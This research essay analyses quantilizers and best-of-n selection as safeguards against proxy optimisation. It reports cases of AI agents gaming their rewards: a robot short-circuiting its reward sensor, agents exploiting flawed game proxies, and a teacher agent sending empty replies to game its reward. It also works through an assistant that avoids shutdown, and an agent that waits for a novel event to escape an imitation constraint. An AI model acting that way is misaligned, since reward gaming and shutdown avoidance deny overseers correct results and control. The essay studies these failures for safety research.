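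Random testing is much more useful when choosing from the top percentile than when maximising the proxy. If the choices the proxy scores highest are bad but have only a billionth of the probability, a million random checks will almost certainly miss them, and a maximiser will still pick one. But if a million checks turn up no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that b, the probability that the proxy is badly wrong about a random choice, is below about three in a million. If so, at q = 0.01 the proxy will be badly wrong about at most about three in ten thousand of the choices made.

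The checks have to sample options from the same base distribution the quantilizer uses, and the people doing them have to recognise bad options. The checks also have to stop the designer from making q too small, because once q is no larger than b, the limit b/q is at least 1 and the quantilizer might choose only misjudged options.

### Where the method is both safe and useful

If harmful options have a total base probability of h, a quantilizer picks one with probability at most h/q. It picks a good one with probability at most g/q, where g is the total base probability of good options. A smaller q therefore allows more success and more harm.

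Suppose the designer will accept a probability of harm of at most ε and needs a probability of success of at least s. For the theorem to guarantee the first without ruling out the second, q has to satisfy

$$\frac{h}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;q\;\le\;\frac{g}{s}.$$

Such a q exists only if g/h is at least s/ε. For example, a designer who wants a 50% chance of success and at most a 0.1% chance of harm needs good options to be at least 500 times as common as harmful ones.

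The figures in the next table are invented. In each row, q is the smallest value that keeps the probability of harm at or below one in a thousand.

| Good options | Harmful options | Smallest safe q | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 | 100% |

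The last row shows that a quantilizer can still work when good options are rare, as long as harmful ones are much rarer. But it would need at least ten million evaluations per choice and an extremely accurate proxy. The third row is more worrying for anyone who wants a quantilizer to do something people hardly ever manage. When q is small enough to make success likely, the theorem no longer rules out that most choices are harmful.

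If the base distribution covers all arrangements of the Earth's atoms, nearly every option is harmful and no value of q helps. For ordinary human actions, quite a wide range of q may be suitable, but the range narrows as the task gets harder.

These conditions are about what the theorem can guarantee. A quantilizer may be safe even when harmful options are common, if the proxy reliably ranks them low. It may be useless even when good options are common, if the proxy fails to rank them highly. Suppose the proxy ranks good options above all others, apart from misranked options with a total probability of b. If g is at least q + b, there are enough correctly ranked good options to fill the top fraction, so at least 1 − b/q of the quantilizer's choices are good. With g = 0.02, b = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, at least 99% of its choices are good.

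### An agent with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to an agent that learns from rewards. Each state of the agent's world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which is wrong in *corrupt* states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

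Without further assumptions, no agent can deal with this reliably. The robot's observations are equally consistent with a world where the shower reading is false and one where the shower is wonderful but the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

They therefore assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that the environment is easy for the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them. High rewards are also common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of the states have a true reward of at least 0.5, and at least a tenth have one of at least 0.9.

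Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. The same is true of an agent that knows about corruption, treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises its expected true reward. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, it still settles on whichever state looks best, which may be corrupt.

The quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in the one it picked. The paper thus sets a threshold δ where Taylor sets a fraction q, but the two are closely related. Because high rewards are common, the agent keeps at least a share 1 − δ of the states. If a share b of all states is corrupt, it picks a corrupt one with probability at most b/(1 − δ), which is b/q again with q = 1 − δ. Otherwise it gets at least δ, so its average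 true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{b}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √b. The agent's *regret*, the average true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything, is then at most 1 − (1 − √b)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would lower the guaranteed reward from 0.94 to 0.89, and raising it to 0.999 would lower it to zero.

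In a world of 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, both maximising agents can have regret as high as 0.999, while the quantilising agent's regret is at most 0.087.

Everitt and colleagues compare random choice to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling protects against somebody who supplies the slow lists on purpose. Similarly, random choice helps because a maximiser seeks out the states whose rewards are too high. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random.

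They also ran experiments in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Depending on the experiment, one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of *Q-learning*, a standard method in which an agent learns how much reward each action leads to. One version took the action with the highest estimated reward nine times out of ten. The other, softmax, chose at random but favoured actions with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last row gives the calculated reward for choosing uniformly at random from the tiles above the threshold.

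| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better in most cases, but its results varied a lot from run to run. With four goal tiles, an agent that chooses evenly among those tiles and the corrupt one still lands on the corrupt tile one time in five. This equals b/q, since the corrupt tile is 4% of the grid (b) and the agent keeps 20% of the grid (q). With one goal tile, the risk is one in two.

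With one goal tile, all three thresholds keep the same two tiles, so they should all give about 0.45, but the agent with δ = 0.8 got only 0.049. This gap, which Everitt and colleagues don't explain, suggests that their agent wasn't drawing evenly from the tiles above the threshold. The grid also breaks the assumption that high rewards are common, because most tiles are worth only 0.1. The experiments therefore illustrate the idea more than they test the theorem.

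Another of the paper's examples shows that the risk depends on whether the agent samples states or actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many other actions all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards chooses the corrupt one half the time, while an agent that gives every action an equal chance ends up there almost always.

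When an agent can't stay in one state and has to choose a whole policy, choosing at random among high-scoring policies offers little protection, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the quantilising agent therefore samples from policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is weak when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between good states, because the threshold must then be close to zero. The agent also has to estimate the value of every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, which Everitt and colleagues consider unsuitable for practical use.

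## When does the guarantee fail?

Taylor's theorem limits a quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times the average cost under the base distribution. This bound is useful only if that average is small, and if some value of q is both large enough to be safe and small enough to get the task done. One of these conditions fails in quite a few situations.

### Which hidden costs does the theorem cover?

The theorem holds even if the proxy leaves out losses of any size, but any benefits it leaves out must have a known maximum. Carey also works out which strategy has the best guaranteed true value under other assumptions. In each case, the designer knows only that the average hidden loss under the base distribution is at most some number k.

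| What the proxy may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited costs, limited benefits | Quantilizer |
| Limited costs, unlimited benefits | Maximiser, or imitation of the base distribution |
| Unlimited costs and benefits | Imitation of the base distribution |

Only imitation is safe in the last row, because any agent that departs from the base distribution can do unlimited harm on average. For example, suppose the base distribution gives actions A and B a 50% chance each, and an agent picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If A has a hidden harm of X and B a hidden benefit of X, the two cancel out on average under the base distribution, but the agent does an average net harm of 0.2X. X can be arbitrarily large, so the agent's average harm can be too.

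In the middle row, unlimited hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the average, so we can't infer anything about the top-scoring actions from a good average. If no action has a hidden cost above c, a maximiser is guaranteed at least the best proxy score minus c. A quantilizer has a slightly lower score and could lose just as much. The designer should therefore maximise or, if c is large, imitate.

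The first row is a reasonable description of making tea, but less so of actions whose effects in the distant future could be enormous in either direction. Somebody who leaves home a minute late may change who meets whom and, eventually, who is born. Suppose that every ordinary action has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading, through such a chain, to a disaster that kills ten billion people. An ordinary action then causes ten deaths in expectation, and at q = 0.01 the theorem allows up to a thousand expected deaths per decision.

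The best reply is that these distant effects are probably unrelated to the proxy score, so the quantilizer would cause ten deaths in expectation, the same as a person. But this is an assumption about the world, which the theorem doesn't prove. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper also describes "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain that the designer specifies. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, questions where the improvement comes from, because the variant seems to result in the same algorithm under the same condition.

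### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

| Game | Proxy | True value | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each moment | Finishing quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus time survived | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

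Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the human games by proxy score, keeping the top fraction q and training a neural network to copy those games. He then compared its results, over five random seeds, with those of a network that copied all the games and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers all got high proxy scores and low true value. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games.

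The quantilizers were less impressive when compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This is odd, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the theorem applies. Trapping the ball can only reduce true value below the score, so there are no hidden benefits. Carey points out that the theorem concerns an exact quantilizer, while his agents had only a sample of human games and copied it imperfectly. The small amount of data may also matter, since the top 1% contains about 38 games in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball. The experiments are decent evidence that a quantilizer beats a maximiser when the proxy is bad, but much weaker evidence that it beats copying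 people.

### When only harmful plans score well

The Hopper quantilizer did well because the human games with the most forward lean were also better games by the true measure. Not every proxy tracks the true measure this way. Suppose a system runs a factory and its proxy is profit. In one factory, better scheduling raises profits, and only one in ten thousand of the managers' plans makes money by skipping safety checks, so at most 1% of the plans in the top 1% skip them. In another factory, nothing raises profits much except skipping the checks, and 2% of the managers' plans do this, so every plan in the top 1% skips them.

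Adjusting q doesn't help in the second factory. A fifth of the plans in the top 10% skip the checks, and the share grows as q shrinks. Imitating the managers carries the lowest risk, but 2% of them skip the checks.

Defenders of quantilizers can rightly reply that the proxy is at fault here, and that any method that selects strongly for profit would do badly. But the designer may not know which factory they are in. They could check by inspecting a sample of plans from the top 1%, if they can recognise a bad one.

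They could also set up the task so that safe plans with high scores certainly exist. For example, they could ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for any more, and leave wire and a bending tool within the robot's reach. People can see an easy way to get the full score, and there are probably many similar ways. But this works only for tasks that people already know how to do.

A different design keeps every option that scores within, say, 1% of the best. This excludes mediocre options, but it can also exclude all the safe ones. If skipping the checks in the first factory scores 5% higher than the best schedule that includes them, this design always chooses a plan that skips them, even though such plans are very rare there.

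### Why not cut off the very top?

If the worst plans tend to be at the very top of the proxy ranking, it seems sensible to remove those too and choose between, for instance, the 90th and 99th percentiles. This works in the example of a thousand plans with one gaming plan. Dropping the top ten removes the gaming plan and nine good ones, and the remaining ninety have an average true value of 7.9, compared with 6.92 for the whole top 10%.

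Taylor's theorems give no reason to prefer dropping the top 1% and sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The system then draws from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so it can make an option up to about 11.1 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, instead of ten times. This slightly worsens the limit on expected cost, and the average proxy score falls. If the hidden costs lie between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the system discards good options and keeps the bad ones. If the top 10% contains 100 plans and the fifty highest-scoring ones game the proxy, dropping the top ten still leaves forty gaming plans among the remaining ninety.

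Cutting off the top is therefore a bet that the proxy gets much less reliable near its maximum, which is often plausible. A designer who knew exactly how the errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take the option there, with no randomness. But the best percentile can depend heavily on how common extreme errors are, which designers rarely know. A designer who doesn't know this and always takes the option at the 99th percentile runs about as much risk as by maximising, because the agent again settles on a single plan.

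### Tasks that people almost never accomplish

If one research plan in a billion would cure a particular disease, the g/q limit means that a plan chosen from the top 1% has at most a one in ten million chance of being a cure. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a model that imitates human writing. A single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

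The designer could ask the model to imitate an unusually capable person. This raises the chance of a cure, but capable people can also do more damage. The post gives the example of a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. According to the post, this is a problem with giving anybody more capability, not just with AI.

A commenter on the post suggests repeatedly training the model on its own outputs while still asking for good ones, so that its idea of good biology research gradually improves. But if each round keeps exactly the top 10% of the previous round, two rounds amount to choosing from the top 1% of the original distribution, and ten rounds from the top ten-billionth. The limit on harm weakens at the same rate. A retrained model may also start to produce plans that the original never would, and then there is no limit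 at all. The post's author isn't much reassured by the gradual approach and thinks there might be a continuous path from a typical human to a very dangerous model.

### Many choices in a row

People may almost never cure a disease, but they often succeed at the individual steps. A designer might therefore have the system quantilise each step separately. Suppose a plan has ten steps and, under the base distribution, each has a one-in-ten chance of following the steps before it, so the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion. If each step is in the top 10% by proxy score, a system that uses q = 0.1 at every step will carry out the plan every time.

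If each of ten steps becomes ten times as likely, the whole plan becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely. Over T steps, the factor can reach (1/q)^T, where q is the top fraction of actions the quantilizer chooses from at each step. This helps if the plan cures a disease, but a plan that ends in catastrophe can become more likely by the same factor. MIRI therefore warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

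The risk grows more slowly if each choice does its own separate harm and earlier choices don't affect which later ones are harmful. The expected harms then add up, so ten choices do at most ten times as much expected harm as one. The factor of 10¹⁰ matters when the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, a trader might buy slightly too much of the same stock every day, which does no harm on any one day but eventually crashes the market.

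The standard solution is to quantilise over whole policies, so that the system makes one choice that covers all the steps. At q = 0.1, no policy then becomes more than ten times as likely, however long it is. But the system has much less control over each step. If the steps' proxy scores are independent and follow a bell curve, choosing each step from its own top 10% raises the average step's score by 1.75 standard deviations. Choosing from the top 10% of ten-step plans raises it by only 0.55, and with a hundred steps by only 0.18.

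Choosing a whole policy is still safer than choosing step by step. To match the step-by-step score over ten steps, the system would have to choose from about the top one in 26 million plans. That could make a harmful plan 26 million times as likely, far less than the ten billion times possible with step-by-step choice. But sampling enough whole plans would take far more computation, at least 26 million draws instead of about ten per step.

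A designer who can only use step-by-step choice has to select very weakly at each step. To keep the overall factor at 100, the system could discard only the bottom 37% of options at each of ten steps, or the bottom 5% at each of a hundred.

### Is a quantilizer only a weak maximiser?

A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 supplies ten bits of selection. Some people argue that it is therefore equivalent to a maximiser that can output only ten bits. They see no point in quantilizers, because safety researchers have mostly been dissatisfied with controlling an AI by restricting its output.

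The argument for the equivalence treats strategies as computer programs made of random bits:

1. About one random string in 1,024 begins with the best ten-bit program. Choosing from the top 1/1,024 of random strings therefore does at least as well as that program.
2. In a numbered list of random strategies, the first one in the top 1/1,024 will probably have a number somewhere around a thousand. Naming that number takes about ten bits, so a maximiser with roughly ten bits of output can do as well as the quantilizer.

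This seems correct, give or take a fixed number of extra bits, but it only shows that the two agents get similar *proxy scores*. The danger of ten bits of selection depends on the options. Selecting from 1,024 plans that people wrote always yields a plan that somebody wrote. A page-long plan contains thousands of bits of information, and people have supplied all but ten of them. If the ten bits are used to select a computer program to run, the effects could be far stranger. So the argument is a good reason not to use random programs as a base distribution, but it doesn't count against using human plans.

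Quantilization needs many samples to provide even a little selection, since twenty bits take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and that nobody intended them to make generative models safer.

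### Building a maximiser, or seeking power

MIRI's argument that a quantilizer would rarely build a maximiser assumes that building one is rare under the base distribution. But engineers normally use an optimisation program to plan a delivery schedule, so handing a problem to an optimiser isn't unusual. If one plan in fifty hands the task to a powerful optimiser, and these plans score best, every plan in the top 1% will be one of them. The designer therefore needs to know that *dangerous* delegation is rare, which is harder to check than whether delegation in general is rare.

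A quantilizer could also seek power itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about this for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Its simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player can let a ghost kill him immediately, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser chooses death under two of them and survival under the other four, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

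Turner and Tadepalli call an agent *retargetable* if changing its goal can change which outcome it chooses. They show that a wide range of such agents have the same tendency to favour larger sets of options, including agents that pick at random among good enough options and agents that minimise their score. If a larger set of options contains n copies of a smaller one, at least n times as many rearrangements of the scores lead the agent to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller. This holds for quantilizers at every value of q. Staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more options open, so agents with most goals will tend to do both.

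The uniform base distribution is essential here, as a variation on the Pac-Man example shows. Suppose an assistant can either shut down when asked or avoid shutdown in one of two ways. With a uniform base distribution and q = 1/3, it acts as a maximiser and avoids shutdown under four of the six score assignments. If the base distribution instead gives compliance 99.98% and each kind of avoidance 0.01%, then at q = 0.01 the assistant avoids shutdown at most 2% of the time, whatever its goal. If the designer lowers q to 0.0001, the assistant becomes a maximiser again and avoids shutdown under four of the six assignments.

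The result is also about agents that choose among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a random outcome to driving to a random destination, and choosing random actions to turning the steering wheel at random. Demski used much the same distinction to defend quantilizers. The result is therefore another reason not to use all possible outcomes as the base distribution, but we can infer little from it about a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour.

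Turner and Tadepalli say that they have not proved that anybody will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Thorstad goes further in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that such theorems fail to establish the claim about power-seeking that arguments for existential risk depend on.

### What if the base distribution is a learned model?

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so the base distribution would have to be a model trained on human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human text, telling it that it is a good person with a certain task, and asking it to describe how it will proceed. The model might instead imitate somebody who only *thinks* they are good. A quantilizer that draws very many samples might also find one in which the model plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.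 One commenter expects an unsafe training distribution to be a bigger problem than any caused by the filtering.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a problem that remains even if the people in the training data are perfectly safe. Suppose that people never press a certain button, but the model gives pressing it a probability of one in ten thousand. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 might then press the button 1% of the time. The theorem allows this because it limits the quantilizer to 100 times the model's probability, but no such limit holds relative to the people, whose probability is zero. Training makes the model give high probability to what people do, but this doesn't ensure that it gives extremely low probability to everything they would never do.

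Cohen and colleagues study a related safeguard that developers often use with language models. They train the model to get a high reward but limit its KL divergence from a base model that imitates people. The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes roughly as follows:

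1. Take any program that predicts people well so far.
2. Modify it to behave in the same way until some event that has never happened before, and to maximise reward from then on.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. The modified program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it a meaningful share of the weight.
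5. An agent that maximises reward can wait for the event and then follow the modified program, at a KL cost of about as many bits as the modification takes to write.

More training data barely helps, because the agent needs a simple event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

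The risk this poses to a quantilizer depends on how many bits the modification takes. If it takes 20, the imitator gives it a weight of about one in a million, and a quantilizer that chooses a whole policy at q = 0.01 follows it with probability at most about one in ten thousand. If it takes 100 bits, the risk is negligible. But a system that quantilizes each step at q = 0.01 gains 6.6 bits per step, which could offset even the 100-bit modification by the sixteenth step.

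The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and got more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

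With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral, so the agent received half the maximum reward every time. The agent used most of its budget to start this pattern and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it started the pattern only part of the time. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

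Ten nats corresponds to a conversation becoming about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who didn't want to be a bother. So the agent probably differed more from real people than from the model of them.

These budgets are looser than those in most quantilizer examples, since choosing whole conversations at q = 0.01 uses only 4.6 nats. But a system that chose each token separately, discarding just the bottom 10% each time, would use 20 nats in about 190 tokens. The failure was also mild. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a simple pattern that an imitator fails to rule out. It does not show that today's models would use this to escape human control.

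As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the *lowest* probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that is still credible. If three models put an action at 2%, 0.5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. As long as one of the credible models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than people are to take an action. A quantilizer's limit of 1/q would then hold relative to the people themselves.

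The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, even approximately, for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility.

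## How do real learned proxies behave under selection?

Carey's quantilizers used proxies he had deliberately made bad, whereas developers of language models routinely select by proxies they hope are good. The proxy is usually a *reward model*, a neural network trained on many human comparisons between pairs of responses to score how much people would prefer a response. One common selection method, *best-of-n*, draws n responses from a base model and returns the one with the highest score. Most of what we know about how learned proxies behave under selection comes from experiments with this method.

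### Best-of-n as a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling is very nearly a quantilizer. Given the proxy score of the second-best of the n draws, the best draw is a random sample from the outputs that score higher, weighted by their probability under the base model. Best-of-n therefore samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, where q is the share that scores higher than the second-best draw. This q varies from run to run and averages 2/(n + 1), or about 2% for n = 100.

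Best-of-n also has a guarantee similar to the quantilizer's. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, so selection makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model's responses have an average hidden harm of C, the winners' average is at most nC. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on average harm as choosing from the top 1%.

On average, it stays somewhat closer to the base model. Its KL divergence in nats is

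$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.6 for n = 100, compared with 4.6 for a top-1% quantilizer. The difference arises because only responses at the very top of the ranking become a full 100 times as likely. A response at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, and one at the 95th becomes less likely than before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is really an upper bound, because a model that often repeats itself offers less to select from. If it always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every n.

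We can also bound the proxy's error by applying the guarantee to the squared error. If the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's responses is ε, its typical error on the winners is at most √n times ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.9 at n = 8,192.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) has a similar term in its bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response, and the other grows in proportion to √n·ε, where ε is the proxy's error. The n that balances them rises only slowly as the proxy improves, so cutting ε to an eighth allows about four times as many draws. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss does grow with √n, but these are worst cases, where the proxy's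 errors fall on exactly the responses that selection favours.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose the proxy score is true value plus an independent error. An option with an extreme score might be extremely good or just have an extreme error. Which is more common depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. An error is *light-tailed* if large errors become rare at least as fast as under some exponential distribution, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

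Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table shows the share of good options in the top fraction q for three kinds of error: a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law where the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x from 1 upwards.

| Fraction kept (q) | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
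|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.01% | 98.6% | 73.1% | 50.5% |

A bad option needs an error one unit larger than a good option's to get the same score. Under the bell curve, an error above 4 is about 43 times rarer than one above 3, and the ratio grows as errors get larger, so nearly every option with an extreme score is good. Under the power law, an error above 101 is only 2% rarer than one above 100, so being good hardly helps an option get such a score. Under the exponential distribution, the extra unit always makes the error 2.7 times rarer, so selecting harder makes no difference after a certain point.

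Even under the power law, the selected options are never worse on average than the base distribution. A better option needs less error to clear the cut, so with independent errors the cut can only favour better options. Someone who keeps the top 0.01% instead of the top half loses nearly all the benefit of selecting, but does no worse on average than picking at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both kinds of result for options whose true value V has no upper limit. They consider only options whose score, V plus an error X, is at least some threshold t, and let t grow. This is the same as choosing from an ever smaller top fraction. If V and X are independent and X is heavy-tailed, then

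$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

The theorem also requires V to have a finite average and X to be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. V's tail must be considerably lighter than X's, because otherwise many extreme scores would reflect real value. If the error X instead has a tail as light as a bell curve's, and V has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options grows without limit.

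They call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a strong name for an outcome no worse than the base distribution. If the base distribution is ordinary human behaviour, the result would disappoint anyone who hoped to improve on people but would not be a disaster.

A system can exploit heavy tails more if it has a KL budget but no cap on how much more likely each output can become. Suppose scores follow the same power law, so that the average score is 2 and one output in a trillion scores above a million. If the system produces such outputs one time in a hundred thousand, its average score rises to about 22, using only 0.00015 nats of the budget. Kwa and colleagues prove that something like this is possible for any heavy-tailed score and any KL budget above zero, and true value need not improve at all. Best-of-100 could not do this, because it can make an output at most 100 times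 as likely, and these outputs have become ten million times as likely.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, based on the language model Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha, which has about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

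The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the written texts both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The written texts are the more relevant test because nobody would use random tokens as a base distribution.

Sampling can't reveal much about outputs rarer than about one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it. A system that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats. Keeping only Llama's best-scoring texts would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

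These results suggest that the two reward models are light-tailed, at least as far as the searches reached. The *errors* could still be heavy-tailed, because large errors and large true values could cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Future proxies could also be heavy-tailed. For example, profit is a natural proxy for a trading system, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

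### When errors go with low value

If reward models have errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value, selecting harder should always help, but experiments had already shown that it can do harm. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that weaker assumptions than independence are not enough. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an option's true value is between −1 and 1, the proxy adds a normally distributed error with variance 4. Otherwise the proxy is exact. This looks like a fairly good proxy, because the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because options that good are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true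 value of the selected options tends to 0, but working through the example gives 1, because a mediocre option with a true value near 1 requires the least error to reach a very high score. In either case the average stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of true value.

Dependent errors can also push the result below the base average. Suppose, as before, that half the options are good and half are bad, with bell-curve errors, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. Good options make up 63% of the top half, 42% of the top 10% and only 4% of the top 1%. The proxy is right more often than not about typical options, but the highest scores mostly go to bad options whose errors are large and positive.

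Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. If errors follow a bell curve whose spread depends on true value and is largest at one level of true value, the best-of-n pick tends towards that level as n grows, however good or bad that level is. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n can do harm when scores follow a bell curve and the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

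*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example of how a reward model might come to have such errors. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selecting for high reward then favors very long answers, including many that aren't good.

Ordinary measures of a proxy's quality can miss the problem because they average over all options. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-n did worse as n grew, even though the proxy ordered the options quite well overall, with a rank accuracy of about 0.83. Combining several reward models helps only with errors that they don't share. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), such ensembles reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n but don't eliminate it.

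### The first systematic measurements

Most later work builds on a study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Measuring true quality with human judges would have required a huge number of labels, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses by proxy score and scored those responses with the gold model.

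As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n results fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

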